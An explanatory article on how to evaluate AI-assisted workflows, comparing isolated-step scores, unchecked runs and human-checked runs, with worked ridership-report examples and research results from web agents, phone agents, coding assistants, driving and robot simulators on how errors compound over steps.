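# Evaluating AI workflows that keep a person in the loop: single steps, unchecked chains and whole workflows

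## The parts of a human-AI workflow and what can be scored

A human-AI workflow is a sequence of steps, some done by an AI system and some by people, that leads to a finished piece of work such as a report or a repaired program. To evaluate one, an evaluator has to choose the *unit of evaluation*, the stretch of work that receives one score. Many evaluators score each AI output by itself. Others let the AI system do the whole task alone and score the end product, and a few score what a person and the system produce together. These procedures measure different quantities, so a system that outperforms others on one can do worse than them on another.

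### One report in 20 steps

An analyst in a city transport office has to explain why bus ridership fell. (She and all her numbers are invented.) She works with an AI assistant that produces 20 outputs: an outline, summaries of sources, tables and calculations, draft chapters, a summary and a reference list. Each output is a *step*, meaning one AI output that a person could check before the work goes on, whether or not anyone does.

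In a *check*, she inspects an output and has the chance to repair it. Suppose she checks after steps 5, 10, 15 and 20, and each time reads only the latest output. Her *check coverage*, the share of steps whose output she inspects, is 4 of 20, or 20%. The steps between two successive checks form an *unchecked segment*. In steps 6 to 10, for example, the assistant builds each output on the last, and she sees nothing until step 10 is finished. She does the first ten steps on Monday and the other ten on Thursday, which makes two *sessions*. The *workflow* is all of this work, including what she does without the assistant, such as phoning a depot about missing counts.

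Researchers define a step differently. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) requires that the actions in a step fit its stated goal and that the step differ meaningfully from its neighbours. Steps are much larger in *Kolab* (Hayati, Setiani and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of screen recordings of professionals working with AI agents, where each contains almost nine separate human or AI actions on average. Engineers who build agents often count every internal action of the software as a step. A task counted as 20 steps in one study may therefore be counted as two in another.

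### What passes from one step to the next

Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *From Tasks to Turns*, write the state of the work just before a human instruction as

s_t = (g, h_t, e_t),

where g is the goal, h_t the history of the interaction and e_t the part of the environment that an evaluator can restore, such as files. For the analyst, g is the question about ridership, h_t the conversation so far and e_t the half-written report with its tables. Their unit, the "Human Turn", consists of this state, the instruction, the work that follows it and the new state at the next interaction. It lies between a single output and a session.

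An evaluator who saves such a state can also restart from it. Wang and colleagues did this with 85 sessions from real users. They let an agent finish the task once from the state before a human instruction and once from a later state, then compared the results. In 409 of 506 valid comparisons the final quality was identical, but the amount of text the model still had to process rose in some cases and fell in others. Scoring only the end product would have missed these changes. Each comparison covers everything that happened between the two states, so it does not isolate the effect of the instruction.

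The formula omits what the person has come to believe, which also passes between steps. If the assistant's summary at step 6 gives the wrong year for a fare rise, the analyst may delete the sentence and still judge step 14 by that year. No saved file records that belief, and a second analyst who took over the same document and conversation would start with different beliefs.

*Carry-over* is any effect of one step on the quality of a later one. It can help, as a good outline does, but it can also compound errors. It can also occur between sessions. *From Task Executors to Research Partners* (2025), on AI assistants in biomedical research, gives the example of a researcher who mentions a budget limit in one session, which should shape the advice in the next. Similarly, suppose the analyst says on Monday that she may use only published council figures, but Thursday's draft relies on a newspaper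 estimate. Someone who reads only Thursday's paragraph might not notice the problem.

The person can accept an output, correct it or reject it, and that choice determines what goes into the next step. Hayati and colleagues counted these responses in 100 workflows by 50 professionals, who brought problems from their own jobs and worked mainly with the assistant Claude. Two annotators labelled 692 responses. The professionals adopted 65.9% of the outputs unchanged, modified 19.1% and rejected 15.0%. For example, a music producer imported a generated track unchanged into an editing project, an architect kept the zoning of a proposed floor plan but rebuilt its walls to fix the circulation, and a video producer dropped a clip because its sound was unusable. Much of this happened in other software, where the assistant could not observe it, so a chat log would have missed much of it.

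The 65.9% is a rate of use and doesn't directly measure accuracy, since people can adopt an output that is faulty or that they have barely read. The labels also cover only outputs that somebody acted on.

### Three measurements of the same work

Suppose the assistant compiles a table of yearly ridership at step 9 and swaps the figures for 2021 and 2022. Step 10 calculates the change between those years, step 15 drafts a chapter on that change and step 19 summarises the chapter. The other 19 outputs add no errors of their own.

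An *isolated-step score* measures how good one AI output is when all the work before it is sound. The evaluator supplies everything that comes before a step from a reference or from human-corrected work. The assistant fails step 9 but still receives the right table for step 10, which it answers correctly. It passes all the remaining steps too, so it scores 19 out of 20.

In an *unchecked run*, the assistant's own table goes into step 10 and nobody intervenes. The calculation is correct but uses the wrong numbers, so the report explains a recovery that never happened. An evaluator who scores the finished report may well fail it, although the assistant has the same skill as before. This run measures how good the finished work is when the AI system does all of it alone.

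A *checked run* puts the analyst back in the workflow and measures how good the finished work is when people check and correct it as they would in real use. At step 10, she may read that ridership rose, remember that the buses were empty that year, and go back to repair the table. Or she may find the figure plausible and move on. The result depends partly on her *catch rate*, the share of faulty outputs she notices and repairs when she inspects them.

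The isolated-step score and the unchecked run differ in the input each step receives. The checked run adds a person to the unchecked run. Removing that person makes the evaluation a test of automation rather than assistance, even if the product is an assistant that nobody intends to run alone.

*pAI-Econ-claude* (2026) describes a multi-agent system for developing economic theory and includes a small evaluation of its written reports. Two configurations each completed five tasks. One used the full workflow, in which a human could intervene only at scheduled checkpoints or after an automatic gate gave a negative verdict, and a log recorded every intervention. The other approximated a plain request to a general assistant. A model and a human economist then scored the ten manuscripts without knowing which configuration had produced each one. This design doesn't show how much of any difference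 comes from the human, because the full workflow also had its own library, prompts and gates. Only the log can help separate these effects.

Even a clean checked run doesn't measure how much the assistant helped, because the analyst might have written as good a report without it. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) therefore treats the performance of the human alone, the agent alone and the two together as separate quantities. An organisation normally observes only the two together, so to measure the others it has to repeat tasks without the human or without the agent. Doing this for every task can cost more than the evaluation is worth. The paper offers a rule for choosing which tasks to repeat, and in which form, on a fixed budget.

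### Closed loops, and whose loop it is

In a *closed loop*, each output becomes part of the input to later steps. The loop can include a person. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023) describes a general loop for automated systems, in which sensors record the environment, an algorithm turns the data into a result, and the result becomes a command that changes the environment. The paper then places a human inside that loop to oversee it. The analyst's checked and unchecked runs are both closed loops. Isolated-step scoring breaks the loop because the evaluator replaces the assistant's earlier outputs with sound ones.

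"Human in the loop" is a looser phrase. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) notes that it often means a way of training in which people give an AI system input to improve it. The paper uses "machine-in-the-loop" or "algorithm-in-the-loop" for decisions in which the AI makes a recommendation and a person makes the final call.

*Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) centres its argument on that difference. Its example of a human in the machine's loop is a video recommender. People can correct it or feed it bad advice, but the system decides what to show. In the paper's example of an AI in the human's loop, a physician prescribes oral steroids for a diabetic patient's knee pain, and the system suggests that she reconsider. She may reply that the pain is acute and comes first, or she may change the prescription. She makes the decision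 either way, and she would be treating the patient even without the system.

On this account, the two arrangements differ in who has control, where bias enters and what evaluation should examine. Accuracy, precision and recall are suitable measures for the recommender. Evaluating the physician's use of the system also requires considering how she interprets its output and whether patients do better. Natarajan and colleagues complain that existing methods "often overemphasize the machine (learning) component's performance" and neglect the expert. They support this with argument and examples rather than a count of evaluations.

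Natarajan and colleagues add that the two arrangements are usually nested. Spotting drug interactions is well defined and suits automation, while the general diagnosis around it needs a physician in charge. Similarly, in the ridership report, the analyst can hand over the percentage calculation at step 10, and an evaluator can mark the result right or wrong. She is still responsible for the whole report, and the assistant's accuracy is only part of what makes it good.

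### What evaluators measure at present

*Measuring Data Science Automation* (Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi, 2025) surveyed evaluations of AI assistants and agents for data science. Most tested either an assistant that carries out one request after another or an agent that works with full autonomy. Of the 34 evaluations in the survey's tables, the text singles out four that deal with collaboration between these two extremes: CoSQL, Tapilot-Crossing, BiasBenchmark and IDA-Bench. In the last three, a language model plays the user. CoSQL tests whether a system notices an ambiguous database question and asks for clarification, but it scores one answer at a time.

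The survey also reports an emphasis on *substitution*, in which a machine takes over a human task without changing it. A typical sign is a test that compares the AI's code with a human's reference solution. Testini and colleagues give no percentage for this emphasis. They object to it separately from the shortage of collaboration, because such tests give no credit to a system that reaches the goal in a way no human would.

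SParC, another benchmark in the survey, scores two units in one test. Its annotators chained 12,726 database questions into 4,298 sequences of about three questions each. One score counts the individual questions that a system gets right, and another counts the sequences that it gets entirely right. Neither measures how well the system deals with a user. Economists have also called for a change of unit. *UpBench* (2025) cites a position paper in which Haupt and Brynjolfsson argue for "centaur" evaluations, where people and AI systems solve tasks jointly.

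Companies that run AI agents seem to rely on people far more than the benchmarks do. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 deployment teams and surveyed practitioners between April and November 2025. Of the 306 valid survey responses, 86 concerned systems in production or pilot use, and 74% of those 86 reported using human verification to assure quality.

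Only 31 respondents answered this question, so the figure represents 23 systems, with a standard 95% interval of about 57% to 86%. The interval doesn't account for who took part. The researchers recruited through professional networks and events for agent builders, and they warn against treating the results as fixed estimates of prevalence. According to the paper's abstract, 74% of teams depend "primarily" on human evaluation. The questionnaire can't support "primarily", because respondents were invited to tick every method they used, and 52% reported model-based checks. It also grouped expert review with citation checks, crowdsourced ratings and human red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), so a team that attacks its agent before launch and a team whose staff approve every output would both count.

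The interviews give more detail on the checks. At one company, the agent recommends a remedy for a technical incident and engineers carry it out. Some teams have a model rate its confidence in each output. They send low-confidence outputs to experts and draw a random sample of the rest for review, so they are choosing a check coverage below 100%.

Pan and colleagues also asked how many steps an agent can take before it needs input from a user. Of 60 deployed systems, 68% stop after ten steps or fewer, and 47% after four or fewer. The analyst's five-step segments would be ordinary among these systems, and an unchecked run of all 20 steps would fall with the remaining 32%, which go past ten. The comparison is rough because Pan and colleagues asked about an agent's "steps or cycles", and one output in the analyst's report may take several of those.

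## Scoring one step at a time

To get an isolated-step score, an evaluator saves a sound state of the work before each step and asks the AI system for one output from that state. The evaluator compares the output with a reference answer, or has a person or a model rate it, then sets it aside and moves to the next saved state. The evaluator then averages the scores.

A comparison is enough to score the calculation at step 10 of the ridership report, but the chapter at step 15 needs a rating because it could be good in many ways.

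*Mind2Web* (2023) applied this procedure to web agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on websites by clicking and typing. Its annotators recorded 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites, averaging 7.3 actions each. At each action, the agent receives the task, a saved copy of the page and the true list of earlier actions. A step succeeds only if the agent picks both the right element of the page and the right operation, such as typing the right city into the right field. The share of steps that succeed is the *step success rate*.

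*Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) still uses this method, scoring each step independently on two collections of recorded phone tasks, AndroidControl and AITZ. A click succeeds if it lands inside the box around the target, and a scroll succeeds if it goes in the recorded direction.

### Averaging over steps or over tasks

When tasks differ in length, an evaluator can average in two ways, which Sager, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, set out. *Micro averaging* pools the steps of all tasks, so long tasks count for more. *Macro averaging* takes the average within each task and then across tasks, so every task counts the same. Suppose the analyst's office tests two assistants on a short memo and a long report (the numbers are again invented):

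| | Memo (4 steps) | Report (16 steps) | Micro average | Macro average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 4 right | 8 right | 12/20 = 60% | (100% + 50%)/2 = 75% |
| Assistant B | 2 right | 12 right | 14/20 = 70% | (50% + 75%)/2 = 62.5% |

Assistant B is ahead on the micro average and assistant A on the macro average. The micro average estimates the share of outputs that somebody will have to repair, if the test has the same mix of short and long tasks as the office. The macro average suits a claim about the typical task. According to Sager and colleagues, macro averaging is the most common choice in research on computer-use agents, following Mind2Web. The steps of one task tend to succeed or fail together, so with either average, 20 steps from one task give less information than 20 separate tasks.

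Both averages also treat all errors alike. Sager and colleagues object that one error in a long sequence can have serious consequences and still barely lower the score. They recommend success on whole tasks as the main measure, with the step score as a reproducible supplement.

### What the score estimates

*GUI-Libra* (2026), which trains agents for phones and websites, writes the step score as

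M_off(π) = E_{s∼d_μ} [ π(ã(s) | s) ],

where π is the agent, s a recorded state, d_μ the distribution of recorded states and ã(s) the action that the human demonstrator took in state s. In words, M_off is the probability that the agent repeats the demonstrator's action, averaged over the recorded states. Nothing the agent does affects which states it meets. The score therefore estimates the quality of an output given clean input, as far as agreement with the demonstrator is a good measure of quality.

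Some workflows provide clean input at every step. Suppose the analyst inspects every output and repairs every fault before she asks for the next one. Her check coverage and catch rate are both 100%, so the assistant always continues from sound work, as it does in the test. A micro-averaged isolated-step score of 95% then means she will have to repair about one output in 20. A test of the assistant working alone would be unsuitable here because it would count the effects of errors she would have removed.

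Scoring one step at a time still doesn't fully match a workflow in which a person checks each step. The score doesn't measure how long a repair takes, and rewriting a chapter takes longer than correcting a date. The person's corrected work may also differ from the reference. If she accepts a sound outline that the reference's author didn't use, every later step starts from a state that the evaluator never saved.

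### Cost, repeatability and finding faults

Many evaluators use frozen histories for practical reasons, even when nobody will check every step once the workflow is in use. A live test needs a working environment and a way to recognise success. In *MobiBench*, Im, Jo and colleagues (2025) counted 17,458 lines of code behind the success checks for the 116 tasks of AndroidWorld, a live benchmark for phone agents, or about 150 lines per task. They also reported that live testing was roughly five times slower than offline testing.

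Complete runs can be expensive too. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists ten runs of web agents on the 300 live tasks of the Online-Mind2Web benchmark. The runs cost between $171 and $1,610 each, and the most expensive was less accurate (39.3%) than the cheapest (42.3%).

Live environments also change between tests. *ElderBench* (2026), a benchmark of phone agents for older adults, includes an offline set because account states, changing content and login restrictions would otherwise affect the results. Tasks can also go out of date as websites change. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) examined 650 randomly chosen Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% were either invalid or had an outdated reference path. Evaluators can avoid this problem by comparing new and old agents on saved pages, but the results then apply to the websites as they were when saved.

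Step scores also help to locate faults. Im and colleagues found that GUI-Owl 7B, a small model trained to operate screens, completed none of their tasks. When they left out the steps that open the app and declare the task finished, its success rate rose to 36.2%. A single failing grade for the whole task would not have shown its developers that they could work on how the model starts and ends tasks.

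An evaluator can even replace one part of a step. In *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024), the agent SeeAct has a model describe the next action and then finds the matching element on the page. On one sample of 30 tasks, SeeAct's step success rate rose from 39.1% to 61.9% when a human annotator identified the element the model had meant. So the model had often described the right action, but the agent had failed to find the right element on the page.

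### Errors in both directions

Scoring steps in isolation hides carry-over, as with the swapped ridership figures, and can also hide the consequences of valid choices. Im and colleagues accept several actions at each step but always continue from a single default path. If the agent chooses a longer route, the test puts it back on the default path and writes the default action into its history. The default path is often the shortest, since annotators tend to record the most direct route.

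On 16 tasks with crowded screens, their test agent therefore had a 47.9% success rate. Human judges who examined its live runs found it had completed only 17.4%. The design also gives no credit for recovery, because the agent can never land on a wrong screen and find its way back.

The opposite error occurs when the reference contains only one of several good actions. The tasks in MobiBench offer 2.95 valid actions per step on average, so a test that accepts just one could reject a valid choice up to two times in three. Im and colleagues measured the effect by scoring the same agent on the AndroidWorld tasks in four ways:

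| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Recorded path, one accepted action per step | 16.2% |
| Recorded path, several accepted actions per step | 34.0% |
| Live run, automatic checks | 30.6% |
| Live run, human judges | 32.3% |

The single-path test gave half the success rate that the human judges found. Accepting several actions brought the overall rate close to theirs, and Im and colleagues report 94.72% agreement with human evaluators. That figure reflects how close the two overall rates are (34.0% and 32.3%), not how often the test and the judges agreed on individual tasks. The overall rate also doesn't show the large overestimate on crowded screens. On those 16 tasks, even the single-path test was too high, at 29.2%. Underestimates and overestimates can therefore occur in the same dataset and partly cancel in its average.

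Some reference labels are wrong. *GUI-Libra* estimates an error rate of roughly 20% in AndroidControl's action types and coordinates, and it corrects the labels before using the data. An agent that did everything right would still lose points if it were scored against the uncorrected labels.

A reference that accepts more than one way to do a task can reduce these errors. In *ElderBench*, annotators record several ways of doing each task and merge them into a graph, in which each node is a state of the app and each edge is an action. An agent succeeds if it reaches the final node by any route in the graph, but a good route missing from the graph still counts as a failure. For written work, where nobody could list every good version, a rating avoids this problem but makes the score depend on the rater.

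### How well step scores predict complete runs

The best system in the main results of *Mind2Web* had a step success rate of 52.0% on new tasks from familiar websites, but it succeeded on only 5.2% of the tasks. A smaller version of the same model had a lower step success rate (50.3%) but succeeded on more tasks (7.1%). A task counted as successful if the agent matched the reference at every step, but each step started from the true history, so neither task figure comes from a complete run.

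The SeeAct experiment added live runs, in which a person watched the agent for harmful actions and judged whether it had completed each of 90 tasks. The table compares three systems. The step scores are averages over three test sets, based on 30 tasks from each set for GPT-4 and SeeAct and on the full sets for FLAN-T5-XL.

| System | Step success | Every step matches the reference | Live success |
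|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL, trained on Mind2Web recordings | 44.5% | 4.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4, text only | 29.7% | 1.1% | 13.3% |
| SeeAct with GPT-4V | 37.9% | 3.3% | 37.8% |

FLAN-T5-XL had the best step score but the worst live result, probably because it was trained on recordings like those in the test and learned the annotators' way of doing each task. On a live website, an agent can take other routes and can notice and correct its mistakes. FLAN-T5-XL completed 8 live tasks, four fewer than GPT-4. That gap could be chance, but SeeAct completed 34.

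*UItron* (2025) reports a similar pattern on Chinese phone apps, where the same model consistently did better live than offline. It too attributes the difference to the model being able to explore and recover in a live environment.

For their live re-test, Xue and colleagues created Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 websites. Six agents attempted the tasks, and at least two people judged each run. Four agents completed between 28.0% and 30.7% of the tasks, while Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3% and OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3%. The re-test scored only whole runs, so it can't show directly how well step scores would have predicted their outcomes.

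On the tasks it completed, Operator, the best agent, took 2.6 times as many steps as the human reference because it explored the site and rechecked its work. A recorded path doesn't include those extra steps, so a step-by-step comparison might have lowered Operator's score for habits that helped it succeed.

*GUI-Libra* reports both step scores and live results for a later set of agents. The step scores come from a corrected version of Mind2Web, and the live results come from Online-Mind2Web, where two AI judges decided whether a task had succeeded. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an openly available model, got 44.9% of steps right and completed 13.5% of live tasks. GPT-4.1, working with a second model that located elements on the page, got 40.1% of steps right but completed 29.7% of live tasks. GPT-5 in the same arrangement got 47.0% of steps right but completed no more live tasks than GPT-4.1.

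The relation between step scores and live results looks stronger on phones. *GUI-Libra* reports step scores on AndroidControl and live results on AndroidWorld for 17 systems. The rank correlation between the two works out to about 0.79, where 1 would mean that both put the systems in the same order. The step score therefore separates weak systems from strong ones, but many of the 17 are versions of the same few models, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 17 unrelated systems.

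The step score is a poor guide to live performance among systems with similar scores. GPT-4o with its helper model had a step score of 57.0% and completed 42.6% of the live tasks, while GUI-Libra-3B had a step score of 57.3% and completed 25.2%. GUI-Libra-3B, the weaker system on live tasks, was again the one trained on recorded demonstrations. Each step score also has a margin of error of about five points either way, because the test has 398 samples.

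*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) compared six models' step scores with their live task completion rates and found a rank correlation of 0.66. One model with a step score of 56.7% completed 13.0% of the live tasks, while another with a step score of 54.5% completed 52.0%. Six models are too few for a firm estimate. A correlation this strong, in either direction, would arise by chance about one time in six.

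*OpenCUA* (2025) provides the best evidence for step scores. It found a clear positive relation between step success and live success for agents that operate desktop computers. Its offline test accepts several actions at each step, so it rejects fewer valid choices. Its live test allows only 15 steps, which leaves agents little room to recover from mistakes. Both features bring the two measurements closer together, so the finding may not carry over to a test with a single reference path or to agents with time to correct themselves.

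### When a prediction is justified

*GUI-Libra* also proves a lower limit for the probability J(π) that an agent completes a task within H steps:

J(π) ≥ 1 − H · C(π) · (1 − M_off(π) − η̄).

Here M_off(π) is the step score, and η̄ is the average probability that the agent chooses a valid action other than the recorded one. The expression in the last brackets is therefore the agent's real error rate on the recorded states. C(π) measures how far the states in the agent's own runs depart from the recorded ones. It is the largest ratio of how often the agent visits a state to how often that state occurs in the recordings, and is always at least 1.

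Two agents with the same step score can differ in both of the other quantities. One may choose more actions that are valid but unrecorded, which raises its η̄, while the other may drift more often into states that are rare in the recordings, which raises its C(π). But if both quantities are about the same across agents, a better step score raises the guaranteed minimum of live success.

The proof assumes that every failed run contains at least one invalid action and that the agent never reaches a state outside the recordings. Even then, for 20-step tasks and the smallest possible C(π), the limit is above zero only when the real error rate is below 5%. The highest first-attempt step score that *GUI-Libra* reports on AndroidControl's high-level instructions is 64.3%, so valid but unrecorded actions would have to add more than 30 percentage points before the limit guaranteed any success.

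### The same problem in driving

Researchers in automated driving ran into this problem before web agents existed. They can show a driving model each frame of a recorded human drive and measure how far its steering differs from the human's. However badly the model steers, the next frame shows the car where the human drove it. In a closed-loop test, the model controls a simulated car and has to deal with wherever its own steering takes it.

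Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-Based Driving Models*, compared models' prediction error with how well they drove. They found that two models with identical prediction error could differ dramatically in driving performance. Prediction error was considerably more closely related to driving performance when they chose the validation data and error measure carefully.

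*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result on nuPlan, a planning benchmark built from real drives. Planners that predicted the human driver's trajectory well could still drive poorly in closed-loop tests. A largely rule-based planner drove very well in those tests, even though it predicted the human's trajectory badly.

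*NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) is a compromise between measuring a planner's distance from the human trajectory and running a full closed-loop test. It fixes the planner's trajectory for the next few seconds and runs a short simulation to check for collisions and progress. The other traffic doesn't react, so the test takes little compute and is repeatable. Its scores agree better with closed-loop results than the distance from the human trajectory does. An evaluator of the ridership report could similarly let the assistant continue for two or three steps from a sound state before scoring.

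### Acceptance rate as a step score

Companies that sell coding assistants often report an *acceptance rate*, the share of suggestions that programmers accept. This metric also scores each output separately, but it uses the programmer's decision instead of a reference. The assistant also works from a real history, which contains whatever the programmer has written, accepted and corrected so far, so an error the programmer missed can affect the next suggestion.

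*Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) compared usage data from GitHub Copilot with a survey of its users. Of the measures examined, acceptance rate best predicted how productive the users felt.

In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured the performance of 243 participants who solved programming tasks with help from one of seven language models, through either autocomplete or chat. Models with better benchmark scores generally made the programmers more productive, though not in proportion to the difference in scores. The programmers' preferences, including how often they accepted suggestions, did not correlate with their performance.

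Acceptance rate can be a poor measure of productivity. A programmer may accept a suggestion as a convenient starting point and then spend ten minutes rewriting it. An assistant that offers only short, obvious completions that save little work can have a higher rate than one that occasionally solves a hard problem and saves hours. The rate also leaves out the time programmers spend reading suggestions they reject. To find out whether programmers finish sooner, an evaluator has to time the whole task.

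## How errors carry over from step to step

An isolated-step score measures how often an AI system makes mistakes when its input is correct. To predict the result of an unchecked run, an evaluator also has to know what happens after the first mistake. Later steps may correct it or pass it on, and it may cause further mistakes.

### The chance of a flawless run

Let e_j be the probability that step j goes wrong, given that every earlier step was right. A run of n steps is flawless if step 1 is right, step 2 is right after a right step 1, and so on. By the chain rule of probability,

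P(flawless run) = (1 − e_1)(1 − e_2) … (1 − e_n).

In *ROTE*, Chen, Güttel and Mozaffari (2026) use this identity to explain why a neural network that accurately predicts the next symbol of a sequence can still fail to reproduce a long stretch of it. If the assistant has a 5% error rate at each of the ridership report's 20 steps, about 36% (0.95^20) of its unchecked runs are flawless. (All rates used to illustrate the formulas are invented.)

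An isolated-step test estimates the same e_j, since it also starts each step from sound earlier work. The estimate is accurate only to the extent that the evaluator's saved states resemble the sound states the assistant would have produced itself.

The chain rule holds whether or not the steps are independent, but putting one average rate into it underestimates the share of flawless runs when errors cluster in certain tasks. Suppose half of all reports are easy, with no errors at all, and half are hard, with an error rate of 10% per step. The average step score is 95%, but 56% of 20-step runs are flawless, made up of all the easy ones and 12% of the hard ones. Easy reports make up a growing share of the runs that are still error-free, so e_j falls from 5% at step 1 to about 1.2% at step 20.

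Small differences in the step score matter a lot in long runs. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the product rule around to find the length H at which the share of flawless runs drops to s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p),

where p is the accuracy of each step. They assume that p is constant and that no error is ever repaired. With p = 95%, fewer than half of the runs are still flawless at step 14. With p = 99%, that point comes at step 69. Four percentage points on a step-by-step test, which might look like a minor improvement, allow runs about five times as long.

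"Flawless" is a strict standard, though. If step 6 gives the wrong year for a fare rise, the run no longer counts as flawless, even if nothing else in the report depends on that year.

### When later steps repair faults

The product rule counts a run as failed after its first error. In practice, the assistant may notice at step 12 that the table from step 9 is wrong and correct it. A simple model allows for this by treating the work as either clean or faulty after each step. Clean work becomes faulty with probability e, and faulty work becomes clean with probability r. If c_j is the probability that the work is clean after step j, then

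c_{j+1} = c_j (1 − e) + (1 − c_j) r.

Starting from clean work, the solution is

c_n = r/(e + r) + [e/(e + r)] (1 − e − r)^n.

With e = 5% and r = 10%, about 68% of runs are clean after 20 steps. Of all runs, 36% never contained an error, and another 32% contained one that a later step repaired.

The difference grows with the number of steps. After 100 steps, fewer than 1% of runs are flawless, but the share of clean runs has levelled off at r/(e + r), or about 67%. This level depends only on the ratio of e to r. Either halving the error rate to 2.5% or doubling the repair rate to 20% would raise it to 80%.

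Testing steps in isolation measures how often an assistant introduces an error (e), but not how often it fixes an earlier one (r). Two assistants could therefore both score 95% on such a test, while one finishes 36% of its 20-step runs with no errors left in the work and the other finishes 68%.

The model is crude because it assumes that one repair removes every fault and that old and new faults are equally likely to be repaired. But the swapped ridership figures may get harder to notice once a whole chapter explains the "recovery", or easier if the chapter contradicts another source. A person who checks the work adds further repairs at the steps she inspects.

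### When faulty input causes new errors

A fault can harm later work in two ways. A later step may carry it forward without adding a mistake, as the calculation from the swapped ridership table does. The fault may also lead to a new error. At step 15, for example, the assistant might invent a cause for the false recovery, which it would not have done if the table had been correct.

If we again leave out repair, and the rate of new errors is 5% on clean work and 20% on faulty work, the assistant makes an average of 2.1 new errors over 20 steps, compared with 1.0 if the rate had stayed at 5%. The share of flawless runs is 36% in both cases, because a flawless run never contains faulty input. The isolated-step score is also the same. To detect the difference, an evaluator has to let the assistant continue after a mistake and count the errors or grade the finished work.

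### The worst case in imitation learning

In *imitation learning*, a program learns to copy an expert from recordings of what the expert did in each situation, or *state*. Once the program acts by itself, its mistakes take it into states that the expert never visited. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that these errors can compound, so the performance guarantee worsens with the square of the task's length.

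Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

Here J(π) is the learner's total cost over T steps, J(π*) is the expert's, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the probability that the learner chooses a different action from the expert, measured on the states the expert reaches. It corresponds to the error rate in an isolated-step test.

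The T² arises because one mistake can affect every later step. At each of T steps, the learner has a chance of about ε of leaving the expert's path. After that, it may be in states that the recordings don't cover, where ε doesn't measure its behaviour. In the worst case, every remaining step then has the maximum cost of 1. With T chances to leave the path, each with probability about ε, and up to T steps at maximum cost afterwards, the extra cost is at most about T²ε. If a mistake affected only its own step, the extra cost would be at most Tε.

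For 20 steps and ε = 5%, Tε is 1 and T²ε is 20, the cost of getting every step wrong. The bound is useless at that error rate, but its growth with T is real in some problems. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen from 2006, in which a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the one before it. In training it sees the correct previous item, and in the test it sees its own previous output. The expected number of mistakes is

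T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)]/(4ε) + 1/2.

With T = 20 and ε = 5%, this comes to about 6 mistakes, compared with 1 if the learner had always received the correct item. With ε = 0.1%, doubling the sequence from 20 to 40 steps raises the expected number of mistakes from 0.21 to 0.80, almost four times as many.

In many tasks, it is easier to recover from a mistake. Ross and colleagues also prove a bound of uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A driver who drifts towards the edge of the lane can steer back within a few steps, so u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If an assistant emails a wrong figure to the whole council, u is much larger. In this bound, ε is the error rate on the states that the learner itself reaches, so it can't be measured from recordings of the expert alone.

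### Getting labels on the learner's own states

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is a training method that Ross and colleagues designed for this problem. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Train a learner on recordings of the expert.
2. Let the learner act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what she would have done in each of those states.
4. Add her answers to the data, train a new learner on all of it, and return to step 2.

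The expert can also choose some of the actions in the early rounds, when a poor learner would otherwise spend its time in states that a better one would never reach.

After a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one of the learners errs on its own states at a rate close to the best that any single learner of that type could achieve on all the collected states. The extra cost then grows with uT rather than T². The guarantee is weak if no learner of that type does well on the collected states. In tests, DAgger steered a car in a racing game and played Super Mario Bros. better than earlier methods did.

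An evaluator can apply the same idea by letting the assistant write the ridership report unchecked up to step 12, then asking an expert what a good step 13 would be, given the work so far and any faults in it. Repeating this at many points shows how often the assistant errs when it continues from its own earlier work, and how often it repairs a fault. This takes a lot of expert time because each new assistant produces different earlier work, so the expert's previous answers are of limited use.

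### A robot simulator that won at one step and lost at 368

Training a system on its own outputs instead of true states can reverse a ranking. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) studied a neural network that simulates ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The network predicts the robot's next state from its recent states and joint commands, 50 times per simulated second. Engineers want to train walking programs inside it, so it has to run for long stretches on its own predictions.

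Singh trained the network in two ways. In *teacher forcing*, the network receives the true previous state at every step. In *rollout training*, it predicts eight steps in a row from its own outputs and learns from the difference between those predictions and the recording. Singh tested on each of ten recorded episodes, using networks that had not trained on that episode. The table gives the teacher-forcing error divided by the rollout-training error, so a ratio above 1 means teacher forcing is worse.

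| Steps ahead | 1 | 24 | 100 | 368 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error ratio | 0.90 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

At 368 steps, or 7.4 seconds, rollout training was better than teacher forcing on all ten episodes. Teacher forcing's one-step advantage appeared on only six of them.

Singh also measured whether a small error in each network's state grew or shrank. Networks trained to predict one step ahead amplified the error at a rate of 0.61 per second, which more than triples it in two seconds. Networks trained on eight or more of their own steps damped it. Their better long runs therefore came from something like a higher repair rate, which a one-step test did not measure.

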